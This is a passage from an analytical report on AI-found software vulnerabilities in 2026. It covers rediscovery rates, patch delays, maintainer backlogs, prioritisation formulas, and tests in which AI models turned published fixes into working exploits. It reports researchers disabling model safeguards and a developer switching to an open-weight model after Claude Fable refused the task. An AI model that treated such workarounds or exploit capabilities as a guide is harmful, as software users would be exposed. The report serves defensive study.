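The true rate was not constant, however. Kim and colleagues report that Microsoft had fixed only five of GPT-6 Sol's 116 findings by 20 April, but only 46 still worked after the September update. The rate was therefore about 0.12 a year in the first four and a half months and about 2.3 a year in the next four and a half, nearly twenty times as high. RAND's flaws became less likely to be lost, on average, as they aged, because the ones that were easy to find were lost first. In the Windows data, a surge in fixes outweighed any such effect.

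These rates have several faults as measures of rediscovery by rivals. The simplest is that for 16 findings, six severe and ten crash-only, updates blocked the attack without repairing the reported flaw. Excluding these lowers the overall rate from 1.1 to 0.9 a year and the severe rate from 2.5 to 1.8. Counting each fix and each surviving flaw once, instead of once per model, gives about 0.8 a year.

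A more serious fault is treating a fix by Microsoft as a discovery by a rival. Microsoft may have found many of the flaws itself, since it was one of the first companies to receive Mythos Preview. Mosk found that by June the companies with access were disclosing more than four times as many flaws per month as in 2025. The surge in Windows fixes may therefore show how quickly a defender with the leading model repeats another model's findings. Attackers without such a model would probably have been slower.

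The error can also go the other way. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet doesn't prompt a fix, and fixes come weeks or months after flaws are discovered. The rediscovery rate is probably much lower for obscure software than for Windows.

Mosk's data allow a rough check on whether attackers were finding each of the Glasswing firms' flaws at a rate of 1.1 times a year. If they were, and they used each flaw immediately, they would have been exploiting about 24% of the flaws by the time of disclosure, assuming a fix took three months. Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited only about 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two-thirds afterward.

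The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by more than half because the number disclosed more than doubled while the number exploited did not change. The fall therefore does not mean that attacks became rarer. Mosk's figures suggest that attackers weren't already using the extra flaws that the firms found.

The comparison is better evidence about λ₀ than about λ₁, since the Chinese models available during Mosk's study were behind Mythos Preview. It also misses attackers who kept a flaw in reserve or were never caught. But the gap between 24% and 1.4% is large enough to suggest that, before the catch-up, attackers found and used flaws at a rate far below 1.1 a year.

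### One thousand flaws

Suppose a leading model finds 1,000 flaws on the first day and rivals catch up after four months. Before then, they find flaws at the low rate from RAND's stockpile figure, 0.059 a year, and afterward at DeepBinary's average of 1.08. If nobody fixes anything, the number still exclusive is

- at month 4: 1,000 × e^(−0.059 × 4/12) ≈ 981
- at month 12: 981 × e^(−1.08 × 8/12) ≈ 477

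Nineteen flaws stop being exclusive in the first four months, and 504 in the next eight. After about eleven and a half months, half of the flaws are no longer exclusive.

The following table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Exclusive at month 4 | Exclusive at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981 | 477 |
| Lag of 8 months | 981 | 671 |
| Lag of 12 months | 981 | 943 |
| Early rate doubled to 0.118 | 961 | 468 |
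| 12% of flaws have a rate of 4 from the start, the rest 0.115 until rivals catch up | 879 | 414 |
| Later rate of 0.145, RAND's average | 981 | 890 |
| Later rate halved to 0.54 | 981 | 684 |
| Later rate of 2.5, as for severe flaws | 981 | 185 |
| Rate rises steadily over six months instead of jumping | 981 | 616 |

The later rate has the largest effect on how many flaws are still exclusive at month 12. Doubling it to 2.16 would leave 245 fewer, while doubling the lag would leave 194 more and doubling the early rate would leave only nine fewer. The later rate is also the least certain of the three. The later rates in the table differ by a factor of 17, and none of them comes from observing rivals, while published lags range from about 4 to 14 months.

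The value of a longer lag also depends on the later rate, because delaying rivals matters more if they will search quickly once they are able to. Each extra month of lag leaves about 9% more flaws exclusive at month 12 if the later rate is 1.08, and about 23% more if it is 2.5.

Rivals may find the most severe flaws sooner than the total suggests. If the 1,000 flaws had the same mix of severity as DeepBinary's findings, about 258 would be in the two most severe classes. With separate rates for those flaws (2.5) and the rest (0.81), about 470 of the 1,000 would still be exclusive at month 12, almost the same as before. But only about 50 of those would be severe, because rivals would have found about four-fifths of the severe flaws and fewer than half of the others.

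Rivals may also not rediscover flaws at a steady rate just after they catch up. Someone who gets a capable new model is likely to run it on important programs straight away, and could find many of the flaws within days. In DeepBinary, the other six models found at most 35% of the strongest model's surviving flaws. If rivals' first searches found a third of the 981 flaws, the number still exclusive would fall to about 650 almost immediately. Later searches would find fewer, because the easiest flaws would be gone.

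In all these figures, a flaw stops being exclusive when anyone else finds it, including a researcher who reports it to the software's maker. Defenders mainly fear discovery by attackers. If attackers make a share *h* of rediscoveries, their rediscovery rate is *h* times the total rate. Nobody knows the true share, but if it were one in ten, attackers would have found only about 71 of the 1,000 flaws by month 12, instead of 523.

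For flaws that defenders can fix within three months, before rivals catch up, the later rate has no effect, and the outcome depends on how many of the flaws are easy to find. With the early rate of 0.059, defenders would lose exclusive knowledge of about 15 of the 1,000 flaws before the fixes were ready. With either of the two-group mixtures that fit RAND's data, the number would be between 60 and 100.

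## How long fixes take and how a published fix reveals the flaw

The best long-run record of fix times comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and gives the software's maker 120 days to fix them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the median barely changed. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that is based on 28 fixes from six weeks.

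These medians cover only flaws that the makers fixed, so they exclude reports that are still open. The sample also leaves out advisories that credit an AI system, so it can show whether a large number of AI reports has delayed fixes for flaws that others report, but not how quickly makers fix the flaws that AI finds.

Chrome's developers work faster. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may be easier to act on, but most are also recent, so the median leaves out any slow cases that were still open when Lbath and colleagues collected the data.

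The shorter the fix time, the less chance others have to find the flaw first. With the rates from the example of 1,000 flaws, the share that others would find before the fix is:

| Time to fix | Before rivals catch up (0.059 a year) | After they catch up (1.08 a year) | Severe flaws after they catch up (2.5 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Chrome, AI finder) | 0.3% | 6% | 13% |
| 40 days (Chrome, all outside reports) | 0.6% | 11% | 24% |
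| 108 days (Zero Day Initiative) | 1.7% | 27% | 52% |

The figures for the time before rivals catch up are probably too low, because that rate leaves out the group of easy flaws in RAND's data. Even so, slow fixes become much more harmful once rivals have a comparable model.

### Checking and reporting

All of these fix times start when the maker receives a report. A flaw that an AI model finds can go unreported for months, because somebody usually checks it first.

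Anthropic publishes counts from its program in which Claude models search open-source software for vulnerabilities and outside security firms check some of the results. Several of the May counts come from a mailing list post that copied them, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The other May counts come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the latest counts come from Anthropic (2026).

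| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed (94%), but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports of firm-reviewed flaws. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or bugs that the maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that many others remain unreported because neither it nor the firms have had the capacity to report them.

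Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the same outside check. That leaves about 28,000 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. Many of those may not be real flaws. As Help Net Security points out, the candidates sent out for review were probably not a random sample, so the 94% may not apply to the rest.

The wait for a fix uses up the defenders' head start. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, warned in June that other researchers with AI tools would find many of the same flaws in the meantime. Around the end of August, VulnCheck's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws at the time, so if all 18 were among them, they made up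 about 9%.

Some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries, since programmers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they change the code for another reason. The ledger is also imperfect. It showed 202 fixed flaws when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity takes the difference as a sign that nobody had reviewed the data properly. Part of the difference may arise because the ledger withholds details until a flaw's disclosure period ends.

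Anthropic said in May that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check flaws, report them, and write and deploy fixes. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, express the same idea as a cost per accepted flaw:

(G + V + R + T) / N

G is the cost of the search, V the cost of checking the candidates, R the cost of preparing fixes and tests, T the cost of the maintainers' review and release work, and N the number of real flaws.

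Suppose a search costs $10,000 and produces 100 candidates, of which 90 are real flaws. Checking each candidate takes two hours, and fixing each real flaw and reviewing the fix takes five hours, all at $100 an hour. The total is $10,000 + $20,000 + $45,000 = $75,000, or about $830 per flaw. If the search cost a tenth as much, the cost per flaw would fall only to about $730.

### The maintainers' queue

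Maintainers have to decide whether each report is correct and how urgent it is. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes Craig-Wood's estimate that about 75% of them contain something that needs attention. Valid reports take more of a maintainer's time than invalid ones because each one leads to a fix.

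The models' severity ratings do not yet help much in sorting the queue. Garrity found that, among the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by late summer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Help Net Security explains that severity often depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker already needs, which is hard to tell from source code.

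By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Lbath and colleagues split the total by how the report was sent. Maintainers had fixed 464 of 1,871 flaws that an outside firm had reviewed (25%) and 165 of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly (5%). (Anthropic's page divides the same 5,087 reports slightly differently.)

Garrity's figures imply that maintainers had received about 2,500 reports by late August, so the number roughly doubled in the next two months. Maintainers continued to fix about three a day, as they had since May. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. The pace may rise as they reach the newer reports.

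But the fix rate was low for older reports too. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have had a fix after more than five months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has since removed some duplicate and withdrawn reports from its totals, so the true share could be somewhat higher. It could also be much lower, since some of the fixes were surely for later reports.

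In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes, including that the 90-day disclosure period was still running and that some fixes were probably missing from the count. That period has long since ended for those early reports. In a passage from its update reposted on longform.social, Anthropic also said that several maintainers were short of capacity and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

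### Bulk reports and selected ones

Low fix rates are common when a finder sends outside maintainers large numbers of reports. Lbath and colleagues compared several programs:

| Program | How it works | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Google's automatic testing, built into projects' own routines | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Google's human experts, selected reports | 376 | 93% |
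| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Google's AI agent, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | AI system, selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Automatic testing of the Linux kernel, sent in bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | Program run by the security firm Trail of Bits, sent in bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | AI findings, sent in bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
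| XBOW, to June 2025 | AI agent on a bounty platform, sent in bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | AI findings, sent in bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The syzbot figure predates AI bug-finding. Linux developers were already leaving about three-quarters of bulk reports unfixed after 90 days, so language models have added to an existing problem.

The comparison does not prove that selecting fewer reports gets more of them fixed. Project Zero's reports were at least several weeks old, and many were years old, when the fixes were counted. The programs also differ in how serious their flaws are and which projects they cover. False alarms probably explain some of Anthropic's 5%, but they explain little of the 25%, because the firms had confirmed those flaws.

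A finder can save maintainers some work by including a fix, though someone still has to review it. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The patches may have been for the easier flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not completely remove the flaw. A partial fix is particularly bad because it shows attackers where the flaw is and leaves some of it in place.

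### Owners who search their own code

Companies that search their own software have done much better at fixing the bugs they find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares this with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, so the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those as high severity.

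Mozilla had built the search into its existing testing system, which removed duplicates, logged the bugs, checked the patches and fed them into the next release. The people who received a finding could therefore fix it and ship the fix themselves, whereas an outside finder has to persuade a stranger to do all that.

Lbath and colleagues report that Chrome and Microsoft have also shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. In the first ten months of 2026, software makers as a whole published 2.8 times as many vulnerability records for their own products as in the same months of 2025, while third parties such as bounty programs published 1.6 times as many.

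These three companies also have large paid security teams, which most open-source projects lack, so a volunteer with the same model would probably not get the same result. A count of fixes doesn't measure how many flaws remain, since Mozilla could have fixed 423 bugs out of 500 or 5,000.

### From a finished fix to an installed one

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the project's maintainers have made the fix, but warns that users may not have installed it widely.

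People can often read a fix to open-source software before they can install it, because developers add the changed code to a public repository, where it waits for the next release. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) found a median wait of 19 days across 18 Firefox fixes. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. If fixes are finished at random times and go into the next update, this change cuts the average wait from about 15 days to three or four.

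Installing a fix takes even longer, and the time varies widely. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices and forces them to restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which patches for ordinary desktop programs could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Another study covered 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Half had the fix after 27 days if the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days if users had to act.

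Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, reported that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. These flaws most needed quick fixes because attackers were already using them.

### What a published fix gives away

Once a fix is public, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, instead of rediscovering it independently. Exclusive knowledge of the flaw then ends, even if the rediscovery rate was very low.

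Finding a flaw by working backward from its fix used to take scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

Xiao and colleagues tested how far AI models have shortened this work. They gave six Anthropic models the code changes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. The models had no internet access and did not see the security advisories. In three attempts per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11, and Mythos Preview 14.

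Mythos Preview also built working attacks for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about twelve hours. Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the release containing the fix behind the first attack.

The team then tested the models on 21 Windows kernel fixes, with only compiled code to compare. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and gained full control of the machine with eight, for about $15,700 in model fees. No other model completed an attack, so turning a known flaw into a usable attack was much harder than locating it.

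These tests left out some of an attacker's work. The researchers had already separated the security fixes from ordinary code changes, which an attacker would have to do. They tested Firefox's JavaScript engine separately from the full browser, which has further defenses. They acknowledge that a real attacker must also choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. They also turned off safeguards on Anthropic's public models that would have blocked some of this work.

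Restricting access to the best models kept this ability from others only briefly. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which attackers can download, could do similar work on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Some maintainers try to make their fixes less conspicuous. Willy, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, describes removing unneeded details from the notes with code changes and then releasing the fix quickly. The notes may help an attacker pick the security fix out of hundreds of other changes. They matter less once the attacker has found the right change, since Mythos Preview succeeded without the advisory.

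### When a rumor is enough

Attackers may start looking for a flaw while its fix is still under discussion. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described a case in August 2026 in which developers shared a proposed fix publicly. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website received requests testing for the same kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were monitoring public repositories for such changes.

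The timing is suggestive, but automated scanners constantly try common types of flaw on public websites, so these requests could have been a coincidence.

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the finding from Madhavapeddy's experiment that AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Willison adds that Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro instead.

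That is a single case, and Madhavapeddy could tell when the agents had found the flaw because he already knew what it was. An outsider would have had to sort the real flaw from false alarms. But the result fits the earlier tests, in which models did far better when somebody narrowed the search. A rumor about the type of flaw and the affected program can narrow the search nearly as much as a file name.

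Maintainers sometimes tell users that an important update is coming without saying what it fixes, which is less safe than it used to be. If the program is small, such a warning may be enough to start a search for the flaw, and anyone who already has a capable model can begin within minutes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants projects to write and release fixes faster.

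### Attacks have not clearly become faster

Public records do not yet clearly show attacks starting sooner after disclosure, as would be expected if models can turn fixes into attacks within hours. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record, its standard public entry, to its listing in the catalog of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws listed within 90 days, the median time was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend over those years.

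Public attack code has not appeared sooner either. The median delay before it appeared was five days in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

Mandiant's figures seem to contradict this. It estimates that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the fix. By 2023 the average was 5 days after the fix, and by 2025 it was 7 days before.

Both sets of figures can be right, because Mandiant used a mean and Lbath and colleagues used a median. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws five days after each one is fixed, and a tenth flaw 115 days before its fix. The mean is minus 7 days, but the median is 5. A few long-running zero-day attacks can therefore make the mean negative even if attackers are no faster at exploiting published fixes. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure also came in the years before 2024, while AI systems were not yet finding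 flaws in real software.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change in CISA's data. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways the catalog misses. Verizon's 26% figure is a reason to doubt the first explanation, although it describes 2025.

Attackers may also have little need for speed. If most organizations leave known exploited flaws partly unfixed, an old attack will still work on many of them. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers have other ways in. In Verizon's 2025 report, 22% of breaches started with stolen or misused passwords and 20% with software flaws. Exploiting newly fixed flaws faster doesn't help much with an attack that starts with a stolen password.

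CISA's data are also poorly suited to detecting a change. The median is already two to five days, so it cannot fall much further, and some of that time may be the agency's own delay in listing a flaw. The catalog also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, so some attacks that began in 2026 may not come to light until 2027.

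The main limitation of the 2026 data is that they only cover flaws published up to mid-July, when Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners and Z.ai had not yet released GLM-5.3. The data are fair evidence that attacks did not speed up much in the first half of the year, but they cannot show what attackers did once anyone could download a model able to turn a fix into an attack.

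## Deciding which flaws to patch first

At their pace up to November 2026, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the flaws Anthropic had already reported, so it matters which ones they fix first. Maintainers usually start with the most severe flaws, but this order doesn't account for the chance that an attacker will find a particular flaw before it is patched.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* argues that the value of a vulnerability report depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw, as well as on its severity. A report is worth little if attackers would never have found the flaw, or would have found it only after the software maker's own staff did or after the software fell out of use.

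### A ranking rule

A team can combine harm and the chance of discovery by estimating how much loss a prompt fix would prevent for each hour of work:

score = harm × (1 − e^(−λT)) / work

Here λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find the flaw, and T is the number of years the flaw would otherwise go without an installed fix. The part in brackets is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw in that time. The team can measure harm on any scale, as long as it uses the same one for every flaw.

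Suppose two flaws would each wait four months and need the same amount of work:

| Flaw | Harm | λ per year | Chance an attacker finds it in four months | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker take over the machine | 10 | 0.06 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Leaks some private data | 4 | 1.0 | 28% | 1.13 |

The data leak should go first, although it is less than half as harmful as the takeover flaw. The takeover flaw would go first only if the leak took at least six times as much work to fix.

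The team can rank the flaws without knowing exactly how active attackers are. If both rates were ten times lower, the scores would be 0.02 and 0.13, and the team would still patch the leak first.

But a change in just one rate can reverse the order. The takeover flaw may be hard to find only because attackers lack a good enough model. If they get one after two months and the flaw's rate jumps to 1.0, its score rises to 1.62, above the leak's. A low rate is therefore a reason to delay a fix only if the rate is likely to stay low until the flaw is fixed.

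Ranking by severity gives the same order when attackers are about equally likely to find each flaw. The order is also the same when flaws go unpatched for so long that attackers will probably find nearly all of them, but in the example that would take about eight and a half years.

The two rankings would also agree if severe flaws were easier to find, but the evidence on that is mixed. In DeepBinary's Windows data, severe flaws disappeared much faster than minor ones, though Microsoft had more reason to fix the severe ones. Rescorla found in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that severe flaws in a public database were discovered slightly more slowly than the rest. Bugcrowd's hunters also rediscovered the most severe flaws less often than those in the next two grades. Severity is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of λ.

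### Estimating the rate for one flaw

Defenders can't observe λ for an unpublished flaw, but they can test how easily other searchers would find it. They can give the code to older or cheaper models, without mentioning the flaw, and count how often the models report it.

Such tests are cheap. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, or about six cents per run. Simecek and colleagues also fitted a model that places scanners and flaws on one scale:

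log-odds of detection = average + scanner's strength − flaw's difficulty

If an average scanner finds an average flaw half the time, it finds a flaw two units harder about 12% of the time. A scanner two units stronger finds that harder flaw half the time. Results from cheap models could therefore help predict how well a stronger model would do.

A single scale is a simplification. An earlier AISLE study with 50 models used three scales, but HoF-Bench had too few passes per model (four) to test whether more than one is needed. Simecek and colleagues also tried letting some flaws separate strong scanners from weak ones more sharply, which did not improve predictions.

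Defenders also need to guess how much attackers search to turn the test results into a rate. If models find a flaw in 3 of 12 runs, and 20 attackers each search the program once a year with similar models, then the rate is λ = 20 × 0.25 = 5 discoveries a year.

Twelve failed runs are much weaker evidence, because the chance of success per run could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failed runs, which would cost roughly $17 at HoF-Bench's prices. It would take more runs if they all used one model, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

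These rates overstate how often an attacker who has to search a whole program would find the flaws, because the test supplies the right files. Pesoli and colleagues object that rediscovering a known flaw is a poor measure of discovery, and would rather measure how long an unguided search takes to produce its first useful finding. Their objection matters less for ranking flaws, because the test gives the same help with each one. It still matters somewhat, because an attacker will probably examine a login page before an obscure file converter.

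Other signals vary in how well researchers have tested them:

- **Language and amount of code.** In HoF-Bench, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each authorization or authentication flaw in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 for those in C. Flaws were also harder to find when the files were larger, even among C programs alone.
- **Attention.** More searchers should mean a higher rate, but vulnerability records rarely show how many people looked or for how long. The number of people reporting flaws in a program is a rough substitute.
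- **A related fix.** A published fix can send people to the same code or the same type of mistake. The evidence consists mostly of individual cases, such as the run of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner.
- **Age.** Pesoli and colleagues consider a flaw's age a weak signal, because an old flaw may be one that attackers have known about for years.

HoF-Bench tests whether different models find the same flaws, but not whether their findings predict what attackers will find. A browser's bug tracker would allow a better test because it records which flaws were found more than once. Researchers could check whether cheap models find those flaws more often than flaws found only once, using flaws too recent to be in the models' training data.

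### Existing scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base metrics cover the damage a flaw can do and how hard it is to exploit, including what access an attacker needs (Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*). A flaw can be easy to exploit and still hard to find. Exploiting Heartbleed took only a short malformed message, yet nobody reported the flaw for two years. CVSS can help a team estimate harm, even before a flaw is made public, but it does not give λ.

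The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. Like CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, it is mainly useful after publication, when attackers no longer need to discover the flaw and the main uncertainty is whether they will use it.

Such filters can save a lot of work, because few flaws are known to be attacked soon after publication. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that only about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of the year. VulnCheck also counted 884 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attacks on 256 of them (about 29%) began on or before the day the flaw was published, so a score first issued at publication would have come too late to help.

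### Whether fixing flaws helps

The ranking rule takes for granted that fixing a flaw reduces harm. Rescorla doubted this, because publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw. Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after publication, and C_priv the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and exploit it in secret. If a researcher reports the flaw, the expected cost is C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a cost only if attackers find it. Reporting is therefore better only if

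p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that attackers find the flaw. If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must be above 80%.

Rescorla estimated p by checking whether discoveries slow down as software ages, as they should if researchers are using up the supply of flaws. Discoveries did not clearly slow down in any of four operating systems. When flaws were grouped by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a convincing decline in discoveries. Combining all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a discovery rate of about 0.25 a year, so finding half the flaws would take 2.8 years.

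Rescorla argued that delay would have some value even if attackers eventually found every flaw, because people prefer a later loss to an earlier one. If a loss next year counts for 3% less than one now, reporting a flaw is justified only if its discovery by attackers would cost 12% more than a researcher's report. With a 12% discount, it would have to cost 52% more.

Rescorla thought secret attacks were unlikely to add that much, partly because observers claimed that attackers' discoveries became public after about a month on average. Lbath and colleagues cite a later study in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, which makes that assumption look too optimistic.

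The result also depends heavily on how fast users install fixes. If quick updates cut C_pub to a tenth of C_priv, reporting is worthwhile whenever p is above 9%. Rescorla therefore recommended faster patching and suggested shifting some effort from finding flaws to patching.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's claim on OpenBSD, whose developers had long prioritized security. They examined 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the first version studied. Developers fixed 39 of the 87 during the first five release periods, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

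Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because finding no decline there would have suggested that less careful projects weren't improving either. The decline they found doesn't show that those projects were improving. They also had no record of how much effort people put into searching, so waning interest could explain part of the decline.

Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better. But Mozilla's fixes surged in April 2026, once it had Mythos Preview. The earlier improvement probably meant that fewer flaws remained that the search methods of the time could find. Having fewer such flaws still helps against attackers who use those methods, but it offers less protection when a better model arrives.

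### Sparse or plentiful

In 2014 Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of the flaws attackers could find. In the passage Lawfare quoted, Schneier thought they were probably plentiful, which would mean American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different flaws.

Geer (2015), in *For Good Measure*, described how biologists estimate a population by removing animals from it. If one catch takes 78 frogs from a pond and a second catch with equal effort takes 57, the catch has fallen by 27%. The first catch therefore removed about 27% of the frogs, so the pond began with about 290.

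The method works badly on OpenBSD's 87 older flaws. The fall from 39 fixes to 33 implies there were originally about 250 flaws, while the fall from 33 to 15 implies only about 100. The method requires people to search equally hard in each period, and nobody knows how much they searched.

Geer's and Schneier's conclusions were closer than the words "sparse" and "plentiful" suggest. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's view that flaws are "scarce enough" for a buyer to corner the market in them, and Schneier's view that they are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that eliminating many of the easy ones greatly improves security. The paper itself argues that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws.

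Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a third answer, that intensive work can use up most of the flaws in a particular program, such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but there is far too much code, changing too quickly, to do this everywhere. The decline in OpenBSD flaws fits this view, though the surge in Firefox fixes suggests that even a heavily searched program can have many flaws left.

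When defenders and attackers find few of the same flaws, defenders keep exclusive knowledge of a flaw for longer, but each fix is less likely to remove a flaw that attackers would find.

Suppose a program has 500 flaws, all equally easy to find. Defenders fix 50, and an attacker has found ten. On average, the fixes remove only one of the attacker's ten. If the program had only 60 flaws, 50 fixes would remove about eight of the ten on average, but the attacker would still have at least one working flaw 86% of the time.

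When some flaws are easier to find than others, it helps to fix those first. If 50 of the 500 are easy to find and include seven of the attacker's ten, fixing those 50 removes all seven, while fixing 50 at random would remove about one. Rescorla allowed that some flaws may be obvious enough for others to find again, even if the large pool of remaining flaws barely shrinks. In that case, the work is worthwhile if defenders concentrate on the obvious flaws.

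### Removing whole classes of flaw

When flaws are plentiful, another option is to prevent many of them with one change, including flaws that nobody has found. For example, rewriting a component in a memory-safe language prevents most mistakes that let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. If such mistakes made up 40% of the 500 flaws, the rewrite would remove about 200 of them. It would also remove about four of the attacker's ten, if those ten were typical. Such a rewrite could be worth many times the work of an ordinary fix. Rescorla's argument was about routine reports of familiar types of flaw, and he made an exception for research into new types and into defenses.

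A change can also reduce the harm flaws do without removing them. Ozment and Schechter note that OpenBSD added protections that made some flaws less severe, an improvement that a count of flaws does not reflect. CHERI, a processor technology that restricts which memory each part of a program can reach, can also limit the damage from a mistake.

Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD's and Firefox's developers made similar mistakes, especially in managing memory, so the same remedy could help many projects. But 50 of the 95 flaws in HoF-Bench were in JavaScript or PHP, languages that already prevent most memory errors. Of all 95, 37 involved authorization or authentication. Pesoli and colleagues explain that such errors are harder to eliminate as a class because what counts as a mistake depends on what each program should allow.

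### Which updates to install first

Companies and public bodies that run other people's software face a different choice, because each update they install usually contains many fixes. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told them in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* to expect a rush of updates as AI exposed weaknesses that had built up over decades.

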